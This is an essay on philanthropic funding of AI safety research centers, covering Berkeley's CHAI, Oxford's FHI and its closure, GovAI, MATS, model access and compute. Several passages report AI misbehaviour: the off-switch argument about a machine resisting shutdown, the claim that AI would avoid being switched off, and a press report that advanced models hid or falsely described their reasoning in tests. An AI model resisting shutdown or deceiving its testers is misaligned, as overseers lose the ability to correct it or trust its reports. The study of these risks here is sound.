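At Stanford, the funder also put more money into one professor's laboratory than into the security center. In 2021 it gave the university $1.5 million over three years for AI safety research led by the computer scientist Percy Liang. It hoped the money would speed up progress on technical problems and help train younger researchers, according to the funder's description in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. The funder shared MacArthur's aim of bringing in young people but pursued it here without a center. Supporting a laboratory takes little administration, since the professor already has a post, students and equipment. But the students learn one group's approach, and few political scientists are likely to join.

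### Berkeley's technical center

The best-known technical center is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016. Open Philanthropy provided about $5.6 million over five years to launch it, and in 2021 provided about $11.4 million for another five years.

Russell's main idea is that designers should not give a powerful machine a fixed objective. Any objective people can write down will leave out something they care about, and a very capable machine may pursue the objective at the expense of what they left out. His group studies machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to infer it from what people do. Suppose a machine is about to act and a person reaches for the off switch. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist, because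 it can't achieve the objective once it is off. An uncertain machine has a reason to let the person switch it off, because it can treat the attempt as evidence that the action would be a mistake. The argument weakens if the machine becomes sure it knows best, or if the person often makes bad decisions.

The center fits easily into a computer science department. Its students earn ordinary doctorates by publishing where other computer scientists do. Some have since joined laboratories, including Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, and others have become professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT. If the grants stopped, Russell would still be a professor, but his students and the center's staff would be more exposed, since the five-year funding that began in 2021 runs out in about 2026.

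### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was the oldest of the four centers and started with the least money. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, had given Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the institute, at first for three years. By 2012 FHI had received £1.3 million from Martin's school at the university, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's first researchers.

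For several years the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. They took on funded projects, including a European Union project on the ethics of improving human abilities and later a study of risk models for the insurer Amlin. Sandberg writes that they did some of this research to pay the bills. Harvard's center didn't have to do this kind of work because it had an endowment from Ford.

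AI became FHI's main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on the dangers that could end human civilization, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI helped to develop two claims that are central to AI safety. The first is that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behavior. The second is that machines with very different goals would share some reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

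Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and more than three times what the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had given the institute up to 2016. The institute grew to about 40 staff. It started a program that let promising young researchers spend two years there, and it paid for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Like MacArthur's fellowships at the Social Science Research Council, both programs brought in people from other disciplines.

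FHI had a large influence on AI research and policy for a center of its size. Its researchers helped make surveys of AI experts a regular practice and organized a widely cited 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. They also built a simple model of a race between AI projects, in which competitors have more reason to hurry and less to be careful if the winner takes everything. Many of its people left for laboratories or government. Jan Leike, who had spent time at the institute, helped develop the training method that uses people's judgments of an AI system's answers to improve it. He later led safety research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Jade Leung, one of the institute's early AI policy researchers, had by 2025 become the British prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

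### How a center with money ran out of people

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had no separate legal existence, so the university received its grants, employed its staff and signed its contracts. Before FHI could spend a grant, the university had to accept the money and the faculty had to make it available in an account. Each new job also had to go through the faculty's procedures.

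All this took a lot of work even when relations were good. The institute's administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it once took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the university had approved it. FHI could choose its research freely, but outside members of appointment panels limited whom it could hire. They wanted candidates whose work made sense to philosophers, and Sandberg says it was almost impossible to appoint people from other disciplines to senior posts.

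The rules sometimes kept the institute from accepting money. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led a project there that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered to pay for its expansion, which would have involved hiring software engineers from outside. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, so the expansion did not happen.

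In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, with occasional exceptions, so the institute could not replace most people who left. Bostrom had hired researchers on contracts of two or three years because he wanted to take chances on unusual people and Oxford makes it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone. He offered an extension to only about 30 percent. Short contracts had let him be selective while he could hire, but under the freeze the institute emptied as they expired, without the faculty having to dismiss anyone.

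By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on April 16, 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to its closing statement. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. Cornell had kept its center going while failing to pay what it had promised Ford, whereas Oxford would not let the institute use the donor money that was available.

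Almost all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. When Ough questioned Oxford, the university repeated a short statement that it had reviewed its structures and decided to close the institute. Bostrom says officials told him that they lacked the capacity to manage it. That explanation is fairly reasonable, because the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its people were not philosophers. A research grant can also add a great deal of work for a faculty office without paying to expand it.

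Former members also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been an administrator there, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Staff annoyed the university by using the wrong email service and traveling without risk assessments, and once the faculty had to pay the monthly charges on a visitor's phone card that nobody had canceled. These offenses were small, but they must have made it easier to refuse larger requests. Bostrom gave the faculty little of his time. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the program for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back about a year.

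FHI and its faculty also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that philosophers cared about well-cited papers in leading journals, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, by contrast, shares the aims of CSET, which it hosts. Its dean, Joel Hellman, told The Hoya that CSET was doing exactly what the school thought critical. A center could still survive under Oxford's rules. Ough noted in November 2024 that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional center that also worked on large questions about the future, had survived in the same faculty.

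Open Philanthropy had little power to help. At FHI's request, it asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. The institute's leaders considered hiring a chief executive to handle management, moving to one of the colleges or the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford altogether. None of the plans worked out, partly because staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

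Then a scandal left the institute without anyone to speak for it. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Officials would not discuss the institute's future with his staff because that was the director's business. In August the university concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Oxford told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The timing partly supports this, since the hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email came out.

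Work on the subject continued at Oxford. By 2024 Toby Ord, a longtime member of FHI, was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school that Martin's gift had also created.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had already left FHI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and moved to Oxford the next year to set up a program within FHI. The program became GovAI in 2018 and grew into the institute's largest team. Its first research agenda helped define AI governance as a field.

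The immediate cause of GovAI's departure from Oxford in 2021 was a job for Dafoe, though Sandberg says that the group left to escape the faculty's restrictions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a senior post for Dafoe, and Oxford told the group that he could not hold both positions. GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his position there, so its leaders chose to set up a nonprofit. They had already considered doing so because it would involve less administration and because most of GovAI's members by then worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

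Dafoe's departure also raised a problem, because he still helped lead GovAI while working for a company that governments might want to regulate, and GovAI studied regulation. GovAI published rules on conflicts of interest and said that it did not take money from private companies, a stricter policy than CSET's.

GovAI took several years to become fully independent. Another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, handled its money at first, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organization. That year GovAI had its first audit and added recruiters, executive assistants, an office manager and finally a lawyer. A university normally provides this kind of support, which a small center might not be able to afford on its own.

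GovAI can now grow as fast as its funding allows. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, and expected six more in January. It spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice what it spent in 2024 and about what CSET's founding grant had provided per year. By then it had moved its main office from Oxford to London, partly to be nearer to the people it advises. One of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models.

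Its largest training program is a three-month fellowship, which took either 74 or 81 people in 2025 (GovAI gives both numbers). About 18,000 people applied, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and fewer than one in 200 got in. MacArthur's research and writing awards went to about one applicant in 19.

If all 81 stayed for the full three months, they spent a combined twenty years or so in training. GovAI also had fifteen research scholars on one-year posts, which brings the total to about 35 years. The Social Science Research Council's fellowships provided nearly as much training each year, but to far fewer people, for longer. GovAI gives many more people a short introduction to the field, including a supervised project and contact with potential employers.

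About 60 percent of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Fellows from 2025 have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. These are good results, but GovAI can choose from 18,000 applicants, and many of those it picks would probably have found such work without the fellowship. GovAI has only recently built a full database of its alumni's careers, and it would also need to follow some rejected applicants to learn how much the fellowship contributed.

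After leaving the university, GovAI still relied on its main funder, Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from a third source, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. About four fifths of the money came from Open Philanthropy. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI another $2,995,207 in two grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. That would cover about a quarter of GovAI's spending for the year, and other grants from Open Philanthropy may have covered more. GovAI also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors, without giving amounts. For 2026 it planned to train about 100 fellows, some of them in Washington, and to enlarge its research team by at least a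 quarter.

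## Whether a program built on university centers suits AI safety

A funder who wants to copy MacArthur's program would first have to decide which grants to copy, because they varied. The program supported existing centers and helped start new ones. Some centers could spend the money largely as they chose, while other grants paid for a single journal or course. A fellowship could belong to a university or move with the fellow. MacArthur's early grants ran out after a few years, unlike the endowments Ford had given.

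| Kind of grant | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| To an existing center | Stanford, $750,000 over three years | A secure center probably grew somewhat faster |
| To start a center | Indiana, $1 million over five years | It survives, with a broader subject |
| For fairly general use | MIT's faculty committee, $750,000 over three years | The results are hard to trace |
| For one purpose | MIT's Seminar XXI, about $85,000 | The armed services took over the cost after a year |
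| Fellowship tied to a university | San Diego, $300,000 over three years | Fellows had to suit the institute |
| Fellowship tied to a person | Social Science Research Council, $6.24 million over five years | New disciplines came in, but no posts remained at the end |
| Temporary | Chicago, more than $3.1 million between 1984 and 1997 | The grants stopped, and the program is hard to trace afterwards |
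| Endowed | Ford's gifts to Harvard, Stanford and Cornell | All three centers still operate |

The table is biased toward grants with a single purpose. Anyone can check whether Seminar XXI continued, but general support may have done as much good, or more, without leaving evidence.

MacArthur mostly strengthened centers that others had already committed to. Open Philanthropy instead paid to start the centers at Berkeley and Georgetown and gave little to older ones, so MacArthur's grants are poor evidence on whether that was wise. They are better evidence on what to do now that the new centers exist and their first large grants have ended or soon will.

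The two fields also differ in which people they lack. MacArthur's planners worried that young people were staying out of security studies, while GovAI's fellowships have far more applicants than places. AI safety is probably shorter of experienced supervisors than of newcomers, and a university can offer supervisors permanent jobs. This favors faculty posts, like the one MacArthur paid for at Cornell, over more fellowships for beginners.

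Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of MacArthur's program with AI safety centers, so the arguments for and against using the model have to come from people writing about only one of the two fields.

### The case for centers

Supporters of the nuclear centers mostly argue that trained people were ready when politicians finally wanted them. Carl Robichaud, then a program officer at the Carnegie Corporation, made this argument to Open Philanthropy, which later funded the AI centers. According to *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014), he said that the Nunn-Lugar program grew out of research and pilot projects funded by MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford. He thought that without philanthropy it would have come much later, if at all. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* also credits people at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings with the only plan for dealing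 with loose Soviet weapons.

Robichaud was speaking as a funder, and Krepon co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that MacArthur supported. The detailed record of 1991 supports a smaller claim, that Harvard had a team that could survey the Soviet arsenal in about two months and that people from the centers later ran the program well.

AI centers have begun to supply officials in the same way. Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, for example, went from Georgetown to the Biden White House. Universities can also bring newcomers into the field at very little cost to a funder. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year, though they call the year an outlier.

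Experts were ready in 1991, but their opportunity came from a coup in Moscow. Robichaud told Open Philanthropy that the nuclear field was strong in research and fairly weak in advocacy, partly because Carnegie, MacArthur and the Stanton Foundation did not pay for advocacy. Many of its experts had struggled to interest the public or put pressure on politicians. An AI program that paid only for centers would probably have the same weakness.

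The second argument is independence. Robichaud argued that governments look at nuclear dangers from a national point of view and so misjudge some effects of their own actions. For AI, the worry extends to companies. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* argues that universities should write the tests of AI systems, because regulators and the public won't trust tests that developers write themselves. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) adds that universities have to keep science open now that company laboratories are becoming less open. Stanford HAI is a university institute, so it would gain if funders agreed.

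Academics have made some use of their freedom to study what AI companies neglect, but they have mostly studied other things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. It came from a project of the Social Science Research Council, which ran MacArthur's fellowships. Six leading American universities produced 795 such papers and five leading companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. Only the academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. But just 6 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, hardly more than the companies' 4 percent.

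The argument for mixing disciplines was stronger in 1984, when few places outside universities brought physicists and political scientists together. Nonprofits now do this too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for how much outside testers should be able to see of an AI model. Five people from organizations in Cambridge and Brussels, MIT's computer science laboratory and GovAI wrote it without needing a common employer. A university has all the disciplines, but its departments may not want to cooperate, as the Future of Humanity Institute found when it tried to fill senior posts at Oxford.

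Universities have a better claim to continuity. The Linux Foundation points out that only a few large companies can pay for research that takes a decade to produce results, and even they may cut its budget. A university can follow the effects of an AI system on its users for years. Krepon, discussing nuclear arms, thinks that large dangers need permanent management and that funders should count every year without a disaster as a success. On that view, MacArthur was wrong to judge its program by whether it had ended the production of bomb material.

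However, continuity depends on the kind of grant as well as on the university. Open Philanthropy's grants to all four AI centers had a fixed term, and it has given none of them anything comparable to Ford's endowments.

### Access to models

The most serious difficulty for university centers is that companies own the systems the centers want to study, and increasingly keep the best ones to themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some people at the companies want to keep future models for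 internal use only.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described Model 2 as noticeably better at many internal tasks. Its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data, but the company had no plan to release it. An academic who studies public models may therefore be working on problems that the companies met some time ago, and may have no way to see the newer problems.

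Outsiders whom the companies invite to run tests don't get much access either. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers often get only "black-box" access, which means they can question a model and read its answers but can't examine the calculations inside it or retrain it. These limits make dangerous abilities easier to miss.

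Nuclear centers had a similar handicap, since their members could not inspect American warheads. But the physics of warheads was mostly public and changed slowly, so a professor who had last seen secret data in 1975 could still be useful in 1985. A researcher who last worked with a company's best AI model two years ago knows much less about the current one.

However, being at a university is not what keeps researchers out. The British institute and Apollo don't belong to universities, and neither does METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do. METR got much more access than the other two, spending three months inside Anthropic in 2026. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), cites METR's finding that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of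 the acceleration probably came from its own use of AI. Companies decide whom to admit, and a university center with good security might persuade them to admit its researchers too.

Regulators could also decide how much access outside testers get. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, the deepest of which lets testers look inside the model and retrain it. They admit that this raises the risk of leaks and takes up company staff's time, but think standard safeguards from other industries would deal with most of these problems. A funder could pay a center to build the secure rooms and hire the staff needed for this, although that would make the center more like a laboratory than anything MacArthur supported.

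### Computing and pay

Computing is a simpler problem because money can buy it, but the amounts needed are very large. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI could identify none from a university. In a survey that year, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at one time, and some 85 percent had no budget for renting cloud computing. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the companies' advantage in computing at more than a thousand to one.

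Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that, by the end of August 2026, the top tenth of its researchers by AI use were each running more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. MacArthur's first grants to Stanford, Harvard and MIT were each worth less than half that per year in today's money, and each was meant to help a whole center.

Small budgets still produce good papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looked at leading conferences on language processing, the branch of AI that covers chatbots, and found that about 36 percent of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs had used one or two. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the citations an institution's papers received were only modestly linked to its number of GPUs, but more strongly linked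 to its total computing speed. Both studies use citations to AI research in general, so they don't settle whether four GPUs are enough to find out why a very capable model deceives the people testing it. It seems doubtful that they are.

The US government has started to share computing more widely. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center. That award is smaller than the single grant Open Philanthropy made to Georgetown's center in August 2021. It will help people who now have no computing resources, but it can't bring universities close to what the AI companies have.

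Companies also pay much more. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, industry employed 68 percent of AI researchers in 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001.

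The share of new AI PhDs going to industry may have stopped growing, and the supply of academics is not collapsing. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts 63 percent of new American and Canadian AI PhDs in industry in 2024 and 32 percent in universities. The number of new PhDs had risen by 22 percent in two years while industry's share stayed flat. The report's claim that all of the growth went to universities seems inconsistent with a flat share, which implies that industry hired more people too.

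In 2025 perhaps 600 people worked full time at organizations devoted to technical AI safety, and roughly a fifth of them were in university groups. The true academic share may well be higher, because many professors work on the subject without describing themselves as safety researchers.

Losing people to companies hurts a center less if they keep working on safety. Jan Leike went from the Future of Humanity Institute to lead safety research at OpenAI, which many funders would count as a success. MacArthur's grantees were proud of fellows who left for the Pentagon. But the public learns less from researchers after they move. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of joining a top firm within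 three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who joined published less afterwards, which the paper estimates keeps about 1,000 AI papers a year out of public view.

### Slow universities and dependent researchers

Universities are slow to hire and sometimes slow even to accept money, as Oxford was with the Future of Humanity Institute. Allen and Taufer describe a similar burden in the United States, where professors write proposals, plan budgets and handle grant paperwork, often with little help. In the 2025 fiscal year the National Science Foundation funded 19 percent of proposals, down from 26 percent. When the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, researchers had about six weeks to apply for the first phase, a schedule that suits universities with staff and partners already in place.

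In such a system, a private grant with few conditions is worth more than its amount, because it frees researchers from part of this work. A university's researchers can also be quick even if its offices are slow, and the researchers at Georgetown's center were quick in its first years.

Researchers at a center can also come to think like the people they study, as Walt suspected of the early nuclear strategists. AI researchers depend on companies for access to models and data on how people use them. Strauss and colleagues write that partnerships between companies and academics usually offer very limited access, and that academics often need the company's approval to publish.

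Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* recommends that academics also take a position with a company if they can, which brings computing, data and better pay. That would solve several of a center's problems but weaken its claim to independence. GovAI did the opposite and refused company money.

Direct evidence that a company has changed a center's conclusions is hard to find, and researchers might share a company's assumptions because they trained with its staff. Foundations can also influence centers. MacArthur's staff steered Cornell away from studying the abolition of nuclear weapons, and a center that gets nearly all its money from one AI safety funder has an incentive to share that funder's view of the dangers. Several modest donors with different interests would be safer than a single large one.

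### Training and testing elsewhere

Much of what MacArthur paid universities to do in the 1980s now happens outside them. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has trained 446 fellows in four years, or about 110 a year. The Social Science Research Council took on about fifteen a year. MATS says that around 80 percent of its former fellows now work in AI safety or security, but it selects its fellows, so some of them would have entered the field without it.

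MATS's summer 2026 program offered $15,000 for living costs and $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks. At that rate a full year would cost about $117,000, close to what the council paid for a year's fellowship in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, so its program is probably more expensive. MATS (2026) raised the computing budget to $8,000 a month for its autumn program and announced a move to three programs a year. A beginner on this program can have more cloud computing than most of the professors in the 2024 survey had.

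MATS can't teach statistics or political science in twelve weeks, and it relies on universities to have done so. Many of its mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so its fellows may pick up company assumptions at least as easily as a center's students would. Fellows also need somewhere to go afterwards, and a university center is one of the few places that could give them several more years of training without expecting them to ship products or brief ministers.

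Testing has moved even further from universities. Governments run their own institutes, and nonprofits such as METR specialize in testing. A funder who wants better tests in 2027 would do well to start with these organizations. But the staff of a government institute answer to the government, which may not welcome their findings.

### How long a center takes to matter

Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law seven years after MacArthur's first grants and 18 years after Ford's. A funder who began in 2026 would get a comparable result in 2033 on MacArthur's timeline, or in 2044 on Ford's. Several people who follow AI closely expect the most important decisions to come earlier than that.

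Patel published several of these forecasts in November 2026. One was Patel's own, and the others came from the interviews *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, assumed that nobody would slow the technology down.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | One chance in three of AI able to overthrow the government within a year |
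| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | More than a 50 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI equal to the best AI researchers in a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

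If Kokotajlo or Patel is right, a new center will probably arrive too late. Erdil's forecast leaves more time. Under his median of 2040, full automation is more likely than not to come after 2033, and also more likely than not to come before 2044. Some researchers see no such deadline. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large computing clusters, but will not become dramatically different in nature.

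The dates of 2033 and 2044 come from a single case, which people remember because it succeeded. The timing in 1991 depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. If the coup had happened in 1989, the delays would have been five and sixteen years, even though Harvard would have had much the same experts. Most foundation grants never lead to a law, so this case doesn't establish a typical delay. A new center could have an effect in less than seven years, or have none by then.

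AI funders in 2026 also don't have to start from nothing, because Berkeley's center opened in 2016 and Georgetown's in 2019. Georgetown's is already seven years old, and Berkeley's will be 18 years old in 2034. A funder worried about time can therefore do what MacArthur mostly did and strengthen existing centers that others paid to found.

The forecasts matter even more for the choice of grant. A doctoral student who starts in the autumn of 2027 will finish in about 2032, after Patel's date for AI that equals the best human experts. An endowment that pays out 5 percent a year will have provided only a fifth of its value after four years. A funder who expects the crisis in three years would gain little from an endowment's permanence, and should instead pay for experienced people to spend a year at an existing center, much as Carnegie did when it sent mid-career scientists to Stanford.

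A funder who agrees with Erdil or Lambert can reasonably fund doctorates and faculty posts, and perhaps endowments. Most funders are unsure which forecast to believe, and could divide their money between these slower investments and work that produces results sooner. They might still give the faster work a larger share than their odds of an early crisis suggest, since slower work can begin later if that crisis does not come.

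Some people favor patience even in AI safety. MacArthur Foundation's *Countering the AI Arms Race* argues that good philanthropy values "prudence over speed" and rarely achieves change through rapid, reactive measures. The foundation's own record is mixed, since the seismic project it funded in Kazakhstan went from first grant to working demonstration in about a year.

Full automation isn't quite the right deadline for policy advice, because governments will need to decide who controls such systems while they are being built, and will still have decisions to make afterwards. If Patel is right, analysis may become cheap because an AI system could write the reports. But an AI system that could do Ashton Carter's research would still lack his years of meetings with senators.

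### Technical research and policy research

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out when they don't. Policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about these systems. The nuclear centers did policy research. Their physicists worked out what could go wrong, whether a treaty could be verified, and what a government ought to know before signing one. They left the design of safer warheads to the weapons laboratories.

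AI policy centers work in much the same way. They need to understand the technology, but they rarely have to train a large model and can work from published tests and budgets. Georgetown's study of the Chinese military's purchases, for example, relied on contract notices and needed no GPUs. The centers compete for staff with think tanks and government departments, so the very high salaries of top AI researchers affect them less. The parallel is imperfect because in 1985 the government owned the weapons and was also the customer for the advice, whereas private companies own the AI models and may not want advice.

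Technical centers have more to overcome, and they do best with questions that don't require the newest model. Berkeley's work on machines that are uncertain of their goals, for example, began as theory. Other researchers can develop useful methods on models whose trained parameters are public, but they depend on companies to test whether the methods work on larger models. A group that wants to study the failures Mills described will have to work at a company or get the kind of access METR had.

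Some work falls between the two kinds, such as working out how an inspector could check a company's claims about its model without learning the company's secrets. The scientists who measured the warhead on the *Slava* faced a similar question. A center where computer scientists and lawyers studied how to inspect AI systems would be close to what MacArthur's planners intended.

Cost also favors funding policy work over technical research. Philanthropists once gave hundreds of millions of dollars to build AI research centers, largely at universities, according to *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, but companies now spend billions, far more than philanthropists give. MacArthur's opening budget of about $8 million a year would be roughly $25 million today. Spent on computing, that would cover the coding agents of about fifteen of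 OpenAI's heaviest users. Spent on policy, it would cover all of GovAI's 2025 spending and leave about $13 million, nearly what Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's center in an average year.
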